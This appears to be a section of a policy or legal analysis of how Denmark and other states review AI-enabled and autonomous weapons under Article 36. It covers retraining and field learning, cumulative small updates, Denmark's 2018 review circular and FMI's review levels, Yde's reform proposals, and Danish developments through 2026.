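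Yde repeats Farrant and Ford's example of the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a kit that turns unguided bombs into GPS-guided ones. The kit makes a bomb more accurate, and accuracy is central to how a bomb performs in an attack. A modification can therefore require a review even when it is an improvement.

The example also shows a weakness in the circular's wording. A guided bomb is still meant to destroy what it hits, so a literal reader could say that its design purpose has not changed. Yde avoids this by also counting changes in how a system performs its tasks. Her approach suits software better, because retraining a target-recognition model may change which objects a weapon attacks without changing the weapon's purpose.

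A weapon can also need another review when only its use changes, because the first review did not cover the new use. Yde infers this from the role of normal intended use, although the circular does not say so directly. Her examples are a weapon that a state bought for use against equipment and now wants to use against people, and an armed naval drone that it now wants to use on land.

### Updates and learning in the field

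AI-enabled weapons can change after fielding in two ways. Developers can update the weapon, for example with a model retrained on new images, and reviewers can test the new version before troops receive it. The weapon can also keep learning from what it encounters in the field. There is then no new release to test, and the version that reviewers approved may no longer exist.

Yde treats field learning as a special form of the update problem, and describes many weapons with machine-learning attack functions as changing continuously. This somewhat blurs the distinction between weapons that use machine learning and weapons that keep learning in service, since developers can train a model and then freeze it.

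The main difficulty with updates is their pace. Goussac and Liivoja write that suppliers increasingly develop and deliver military AI as a service, which they update and retrain while armed forces are using it. In the scenario with the tyres, the enemy's trick led to a software update. McKee and Colclough think armies may need to make such changes within hours. They describe the US Army's centralised reviews as a single point of failure that cannot keep up, and propose either letting unit lawyers do preliminary reviews or letting headquarters approve a base system while commanders and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it.

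Local reviews would be faster, but Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to the experts who have it. For example, a hurried update might teach the system to recognise tanks covered in tyres, but also to attack a lorry carrying tyres. The legal adviser would need to know whether anyone had tested the new version on civilian vehicles as well as disguised tanks.

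Systems that learn in the field are harder to review. Goussac argued in an ICRC post that a review of a system that learns after activation would in effect become invalid as soon as the system entered use. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), Sanders and Copeland called for ongoing review of the changes such a weapon makes to its own method of operation.

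Yde would require a new review only when learning affects the weapon's offensive capabilities. She admits that there is no precise test for when this happens, and that it may happen without anyone noticing, since people cannot see inside the system. She considers three remedies:

- Armed forces could systematically monitor weapons that use machine learning in their attack functions, such as target recognition.
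- If monitoring is technically impossible, they could examine and retest the weapons at fixed intervals to see whether they need a new review.
- The system itself could report what it has learned and how it has changed, so that an operator could decide whether a further review is necessary. In 2021 this was still a subject of research, and Yde did not know when it would be ready.

Monitoring can record what a weapon attacks, but a dangerous change may stay hidden until the weapon encounters an object it should not attack. A weapon tested periodically could change the day after it passes and remain in use until the next test, so the interval between tests should depend on how fast the weapon learns. A self-report might show that thousands of internal values have changed but not what the change means for civilians, so operators would still have to run the altered system through a fixed set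 of test cases and compare the results with the earlier ones.

Yde does not list the simplest safeguard, which is to freeze the model during operations. The weapon could still collect data, and developers could use it to train and test a new version, as with an ordinary update. The weapon would adapt more slowly, which may be hard to accept in a war where the enemy changes its methods every few days.

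### Whether small changes can escape review

Vestner and Borgesano take a possible standard from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Under it, a system needs a new review after significant changes, but not after minor ones that leave its operational effects the same. They admit that the boundary is hard to define in practice.

A series of small changes could pass this test if reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose a system misidentifies 1% of objects, and each of ten updates adds 0.2 percentage points to that rate. In 300 trials, the system would make an average of 3 errors before the first update and 3.6 after it, a difference too small to notice. After the tenth update, the error rate would be 3%, and 300 trials would produce about 9 errors.

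Each new version of a weapon should be compared with the last version that reviewers approved, because their legal approval rests on evidence about that version. Yde does not specify a baseline, but this one fits her concern with whether the weapon in use still performs as the review assumed.

Delegates at the UN talks met a similar problem in 2026. Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament negotiations, recorded some concern about draft wording that would bar a system from "significantly" modifying its mission parameters without human intervention. The word "significantly" could allow many smaller modifications. A few delegates also wanted the text to provide for new training and technical support when developers modify AI systems.

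States may have a duty to check changes even if Article 36 does not require a new review. Goussac and Liivoja rely on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect humanitarian law and ensure respect for it. This duty does not depend on whether a weapon is "new", and it continues after fielding. Buchan agrees that it requires reviews before weapons enter use, but points out that it is narrower than Article 36 because it concerns only humanitarian law and does not require reviews as early as a weapon's study and development.

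### Repeat reviews in current practice

According to McKee and Colclough, the US Defense Department already requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, including autonomous ones. Under Army rules, if soldiers substantially change a fielded system's intended use or anticipated effects, the original legal opinion becomes invalid and the Army's National Security Law Division must review the system again. This matches Yde's advice to consider a new review at every major update. The rules don't settle when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics requires another review, and McKee and Colclough urge the Army to decide this.

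Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany combines reviews of cyber means with operational planning and the duty to take precautions, and they think states could do the same for AI. A review for each operation would catch changes that a single review before purchase would miss, but it would leave less time for trials.

There is less evidence that armed forces use Yde's other remedies. McKee and Colclough, Vestner and Borgesano, and Goussac and Liivoja all discuss systems that change, but none gives an example of a force that continuously monitors learning weapons, retests them at fixed intervals or relies on their self-reports. Some forces may do so without this being publicly known. States have no obligation to publish their reviews, and Goussac and Liivoja, in their 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, describe public information on state practice as relatively limited.

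## Denmark's review procedure and Yde's proposals for reform

Yde writes in *Autonome våbensystemer og kunstig intelligens i danske våbenscreeninger*, a short memo based on her report, that few states have set up systematic weapons reviews and even fewer have published details of their procedures. Denmark keeps the results of its reviews confidential, but the main rules for them are public.

### From accession to the review circular

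When the Danish Parliament approved accession to Protocol I, the notes to its resolution made Defence Command, the headquarters of the armed forces, responsible for reviews. Yde found little information about the decades that followed. In 2001 the Ministry of Defence told the Danish Red Cross that Denmark had no formal review procedure. It said that the army, navy and air force each handled their own compliance with Article 36 as part of ordinary procurement and development.

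The Danish Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsministeriet) explained in its 2016 military manual which equipment Denmark thinks it must review and which legal rules apply. It then established the formal procedure in a review circular, *Cirkulære om folkeretlig vurdering* (2018), which took effect on 1 July that year. The circular made FMI, the defence acquisition and logistics agency, responsible for reviewing the weapons, weapon systems and means of warfare that it develops or buys for the armed forces.

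Later in 2018 FMI issued an internal rule, FMI BST 640-04, which sorts reviews into two levels. According to an answer to a parliamentary committee (Folketinget's *FOU Alm.del*), FMI's internal rules are authoritative, while its guides describe only one possible way to do a task. But FMI can change its rules whenever it sees a need, so the levels have a weaker legal footing than the circular.

### How a review proceeds

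FMI first decides whether a purchase or project needs a review. The circular counts joint purchases with other states, and some weapons that Danish troops borrow on a mission, as acquisitions. It also provides for reviews of weapons already in service, especially when Denmark takes on new legal obligations or a weapon affects its targets differently than expected. If Denmark joined a future protocol on autonomous weapons, FMI might therefore have to re-examine systems it had already approved.

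FMI then puts together a team for the case. Every authority under the ministry must lend experts on request. Defence Command gives legal advice, and the armed forces' medical service advises on what a weapon does to the human body. Yde writes that FMI can make Defence Command jointly responsible for a review, but the circular requires Defence Command only to provide legal guidance, so responsibility for the conclusion seems to stay with FMI.

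The review must take place as early as possible, and a development project may need several reviews. Yde cites the ICRC's advice that a state developing its own weapon should review the concept and design, then review the weapon again at later stages. A state that buys a finished weapon cannot review it during development, but it should complete its review before deciding to buy. Engineers can also act on early legal advice more easily, because a design is easier to change than a finished product.

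The team's written report must describe the weapon's design purpose, normal intended use, reliability and effect on the target, as well as the risks of using it as intended. Where relevant, it must also assess injuries and environmental damage. FMI's template for the report has no heading for operational risks, which puzzled Yde because the circular expressly requires the report to cover them. She acknowledges that reviewers may consider these risks in the overall legal assessment. A heading would still help, since a reviewer could easily forget to consider what happens when an enemy jams the weapon's datalink.

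Sections 6 and 10 of the circular are in some tension over timing. Under section 6, an authority may not sign a contract or approve a weapon for operational use until it has documented whether a review is necessary and what any review concluded. Section 10 requires this documentation by delivery or entry into service at the latest. FMI could satisfy both by doing a preliminary review before signing the contract and a final one before troops use the weapon. With an AI-enabled weapon, however, the most informative trials may be possible only after delivery, when Denmark has already paid and has a strong reason to want a favourable conclusion.

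The ministry may not see every review. For purchases above 60 million kroner (about €8 million), when FMI asks the ministry for permission to invite bids, it must say whether a review is needed, and it must later report the result. For cheaper purchases, the circular requires this information only if FMI asks the ministry for permission to sign a contract. FMI must still review cheaper weapons, and these can also raise difficult legal questions. For example, a small batch of drones that choose their own targets could cost far less than 60 million kroner.

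### The two levels

Level 1 covers firearms, launchers and platforms such as aircraft, ships and tanks. These carry or fire a weapon but do not directly affect the target themselves. Level 1 also covers weapons that do affect a target directly but are designed only for use against equipment. FMI generally regards all of these as legally unproblematic and deals with them mainly at an annual meeting, where the unit responsible for the equipment presents the technical information and Defence Command advises on the law. If a weapon turns out to be more problematic than expected, FMI can move it to level 2.

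Level 2 covers weapons designed to act directly on people. FMI plans these reviews together with the purchase, and may order trials and bring in outside experts. The legal assessment and any trials take place while FMI evaluates the bids. Early in the process, FMI considers whether the trials that compare the bids could also provide evidence for the review. Yde strongly approves of this because it could avoid an expensive second round of testing.

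The levels sort weapons by their effect on the target, which made sense when a person always chose the target. They work less well for the drone in the earlier example, which searches farmland for armoured vehicles and attacks them without anyone's approval. Yde does not discuss such a case, but under FMI's rule as she describes it, the drone could start at level 1 because it is designed to destroy equipment. The annual meeting would then consider it on paper, even though every tank has a crew and the drone might mistake a tractor for a tank. FMI could move it to level 2, but only if someone recognised the problem from documents that may reveal little about how a machine-learning system behaves.

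Targeting software fits the levels even less well. A program that suggests targets does not directly affect them, so it looks more like a level 1 item than a level 2 item, even if many attacks rely on its suggestions.

### Three outcomes and their effect

Yde infers from the circular that a review can find a weapon lawful, lawful with restrictions, or unlawful. She says that the circular gives no instructions on the possible outcomes, but section 10 suggests ending the report's title with "outside Article 36", "lawful", "unlawful" or "restriction" (in translation). The first label means that no review was necessary, and the other three match the outcomes Yde infers.

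If a weapon is lawful only with restrictions, FMI must tell the ministry how it plans to communicate and enforce them. FMI also records the restrictions in DeMars, the armed forces' management system, where the units that use the weapon can see them. A database entry may not be enough for an autonomous weapon. If the weapon must keep a minimum distance from buildings, for example, programmers could build that limit into the software, and reviewers could test whether it works.

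The circular does not expressly forbid the purchase of a weapon that fails its review. Section 6 requires only documentation of the result, so read literally, a report concluding that the weapon is unlawful would satisfy it. Yde finds it hard to read the circular this way and treats a favourable result, with or without restrictions, as a condition of acquisition or use. The duty to enforce restrictions supports her reading, since it would make little sense if FMI had to respect a partial prohibition but could ignore a total one. Adding a sentence to the circular could remove the doubt.

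Yde reads Denmark's review procedure as stricter than those of Germany, Belgium and Norway, where the result of a review is only advisory and officials such as the chief of defence or the defence minister can set it aside. She takes this comparison from research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in the 2010s. It may be out of date, because it is hard to find public evidence of whether the three countries still follow this practice.

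The practical difference between binding and advisory reviews may also be smaller than it seems. A minister who overrules a review does not make the weapon lawful, and the state would still be responsible for any unlawful use. The Danish ministry wrote the circular and can amend it. But because the result is binding in Denmark, someone would have to change the rules before buying a weapon that had failed its review, whereas an advisory system lets a minister or commander overrule the result.

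### A standing committee

Because FMI assembles a new team for each review, it can choose experts who suit the weapon. But according to Yde, many of them take part in few reviews and gain little experience. She expects this to become a bigger problem as weapons grow more complex, because reviewers will need to understand law, engineering, testing and military operations well enough to question each other's conclusions. Lawyers, for example, must know how troops will use a weapon before they can write restrictions that make up for its technical weaknesses.

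Yde therefore recommends that Denmark evaluate how it organises reviews and carefully consider setting up a standing committee. Its members would have special training in weapons reviews and represent all the relevant fields.

Yde sees good reasons for leaving the main responsibility for reviews with FMI, which already runs most purchases. She quotes J. McClelland, a writer on weapons reviews, who argues that a review must be part of the acquisition process to influence it. A committee that met separately might give its advice too late, but a committee could keep the same members across reviews and still work inside FMI's process.

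Permanent members from outside FMI could also help with a problem Yde does not raise. FMI is responsible both for buying weapons and for deciding whether Denmark may lawfully use them, so its staff may feel pressure not to stop a purchase they have worked on for years. The proposal's main weakness is that a small country may buy few autonomous weapons. Committee members would gain general experience from reviewing other weapons, but might still have to learn about autonomous ones from exercises and from colleagues abroad.

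### A separate procedure for autonomous weapons

Yde also proposes a special procedure, perhaps a level 3, for every system that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, however simple or complex its decision process is. She would also include AI-based software that selects targets or estimates civilian harm, if commanders base their attacks on its output.

A weapon at level 3 would not be presumed unlawful. With the label, FMI would know from the start that it needs technical experts and a plan for trials, and reviewers would avoid a long argument about whether a system is "truly" autonomous. The drone in the example would go straight to level 3 because its classification depends on who selects the target.

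The drawback is that level 3 would also cover simple devices such as anti-vehicle mines, which reviewers can understand without machine-learning experts. Yde's wording suggests a way round this, since she speaks of treating all such systems under the same procedure "initially" (in translation). FMI could start them all at level 3 and quickly release from it those whose behaviour is easy to predict. This seems the most useful of her proposals, and it may be the easiest to introduce, because FMI could do so by changing its own internal rule.

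### Sharing the cost of testing

Yde expects that very few states will be able to afford the facilities for testing highly autonomous weapons. In her English abstract, she recommends "significant resources" for testing, including trained staff, procedures and facilities. The more modest Danish recommendations are to strengthen the armed forces' own expertise gradually. FMI would not have to employ its own experts in both weapons and AI, but it would need access to them, which is also expensive.

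One way to save money is to work with manufacturers, who know their products best and already test them against industrial standards. Yde suggests combining these tests with the ones a review needs. Much of the information involved is classified or commercially sensitive, and she thinks politicians would have to find a way for companies and public authorities to share it safely.

A company also wants to sell its weapon, and Yde warns that its product description may leave out weaknesses. The circular offers some protection because reviewers may use a manufacturer's data but cannot substitute it for Denmark's own assessment. The report should also explain how FMI dealt with the data. This protection works only if FMI has enough expertise to judge the data, so Denmark still has to invest in its own testers even if it cooperates with industry. FMI could also choose some test scenarios itself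 and keep them from the company until the day of the trial, so that engineers could not tune the system to pass them.

Cooperation with other states could spread the costs further. Yde suggests sharing test data, procedures and facilities, and taking part in forums such as NATO's Science and Technology Organization. Yde thinks there are strong reasons to exchange procedures and possibly results. Secrecy is an obstacle here too, since Denmark would have to show its partners some of what it now keeps confidential.

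Treaty obligations differ between states, so the circular allows FMI to consider other states' reviews but not to rely on them instead of its own. Sharing test data avoids most of this problem. The number of tractors that a drone attacked in a trial does not depend on which treaties a state has joined, so Denmark could use that figure if the trial matched the way it intends to use the drone.

All of this takes time, and the circular makes no exception for urgent purchases. A slow review could leave soldiers without a weapon they need, or tempt officials to treat the review as a formality. Starting the review early would reduce the delay, but only if FMI already has the people and test procedures in place. Yde did not think Denmark had to adopt every proposal in 2021, as she expected several of the problems to become serious only over the following years and decades. But she argued that the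 earlier Denmark began, especially on organisation and training, the better prepared it would be.

### What Denmark has done since 2021

There is no public sign that Denmark has set up a standing committee or added a level 3. The circular committed the ministry to considering a revision within five years, by July 2023. If it did, no revision is apparent, since the official legal database still listed the original text as in force on 10 January 2026. FMI could have changed the levels in its internal rule without announcing it, so Yde's account of them is reliable only for 2021.

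Meanwhile, the armed forces have moved quickly towards the technology that concerned her. In June 2026 they announced an AI centre in the Defence Staff, with a laboratory to develop AI for all the services. Defence minister Jeppe Bruus said investment in AI would strengthen the use of autonomous systems, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret etablerer et nyt center for kunstig intelligens* (2026). The centre had opened by early September, when Hahn-Nissen's *Nyt AI-center skal øge dansk kampkraft* (2026) listed faster decisions and better use of data among the centre's aims.

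The circular does not clearly assign responsibility for reviewing a targeting program that the new AI centre develops for itself. Section 3 makes an authority other than FMI responsible for the review when it develops a weapon or weapon system. Unlike the clause on FMI, this clause does not mention means of warfare, the category that includes targeting software. Denmark's general duty of review still covers such software.

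In October 2026 FMI ordered an AI-enabled command system from the Danish company Systematic, according to B.T.'s *Kunstig intelligens skal hjælpe Forsvaret med at opdage dronetrusler* (2026). The system uses AI to find patterns and possible threats in large amounts of data about drones. It will connect to existing drone defences and share information with the police. It probably counts as a means of warfare, because it directly affects Denmark's defensive capacity. Yde's special procedure would apply only if the armed forces based their decisions to attack on the system's output.

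The pressure for speed has also grown. McGhie (2026) reports in *Forsvaret hasteindkøber robotter* that in November 2026 the armed forces ordered 12 unmanned ground vehicles from the Danish-Ukrainian company Dropla Tech, calling it "urgently necessary" (in translation) to train soldiers to use unmanned systems in war. An annual review meeting is poorly suited to urgent purchases, and a future one could be for weapons that choose their own targets.

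Some developments resemble Yde's proposals on testing. Former defence minister Troels Lund Poulsen told Parliament that companies had gained more opportunities to test products with the armed forces since the government's industrial strategy of August 2021 (Poulsen, in *FOU Alm.del*). In a later answer, he described a drone centre meant to coordinate development and testing with companies and researchers. These initiatives could give reviewers staff and sites for testing. But their stated purpose is to develop technology and industry, and trials designed for that purpose may never check whether a drone attacks civilian vehicles such as tractors.

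Graae (2026), in *Danmark får adgang til kampdata fra Ukraine til forsvarsindustrien*, reported that a new agreement also gives the armed forces access to Ukrainian combat data. This could help testers make trials more realistic. Reviewers would have to withhold some of the data from developers, because a system tested on its own training data would appear to perform better than it does. They would also need other data for places unlike the Ukrainian front.

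Denmark has said less about its rules for human control. In May 2025 a parliamentary question asked Poulsen what formal or informal rules governed a "human in the loop" when weapons fire, and how FMI applied them to new purchases. Poulsen (2025), in *Spørgsmål nr. 306*, replied that he could not meet the deadline and expected to answer by the end of June. Parliament's page for the question (Folketinget, *Spørgsmål 306*, 2025) lists it as unanswered but may be out of date. An answer would show whether Danish buyers already apply a standard of human control that reviewers could test.

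The fullest recent statement of Denmark's position on international rules seems to be foreign minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen's October 2023 reply to a question about whether he would lead work on a binding treaty. Rasmussen (2023), in *URU alm. del*, did not promise to do so, but he supported a two-step approach with ten other European countries, including Germany, France and Norway. States would first declare that lethal autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law are prohibited, and then agree on the need to regulate the rest. He wanted the talks to stay within the UN and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they will continue in 2027. Even if states took the first step, Denmark would need its own reviews to determine which weapons the prohibition covered.
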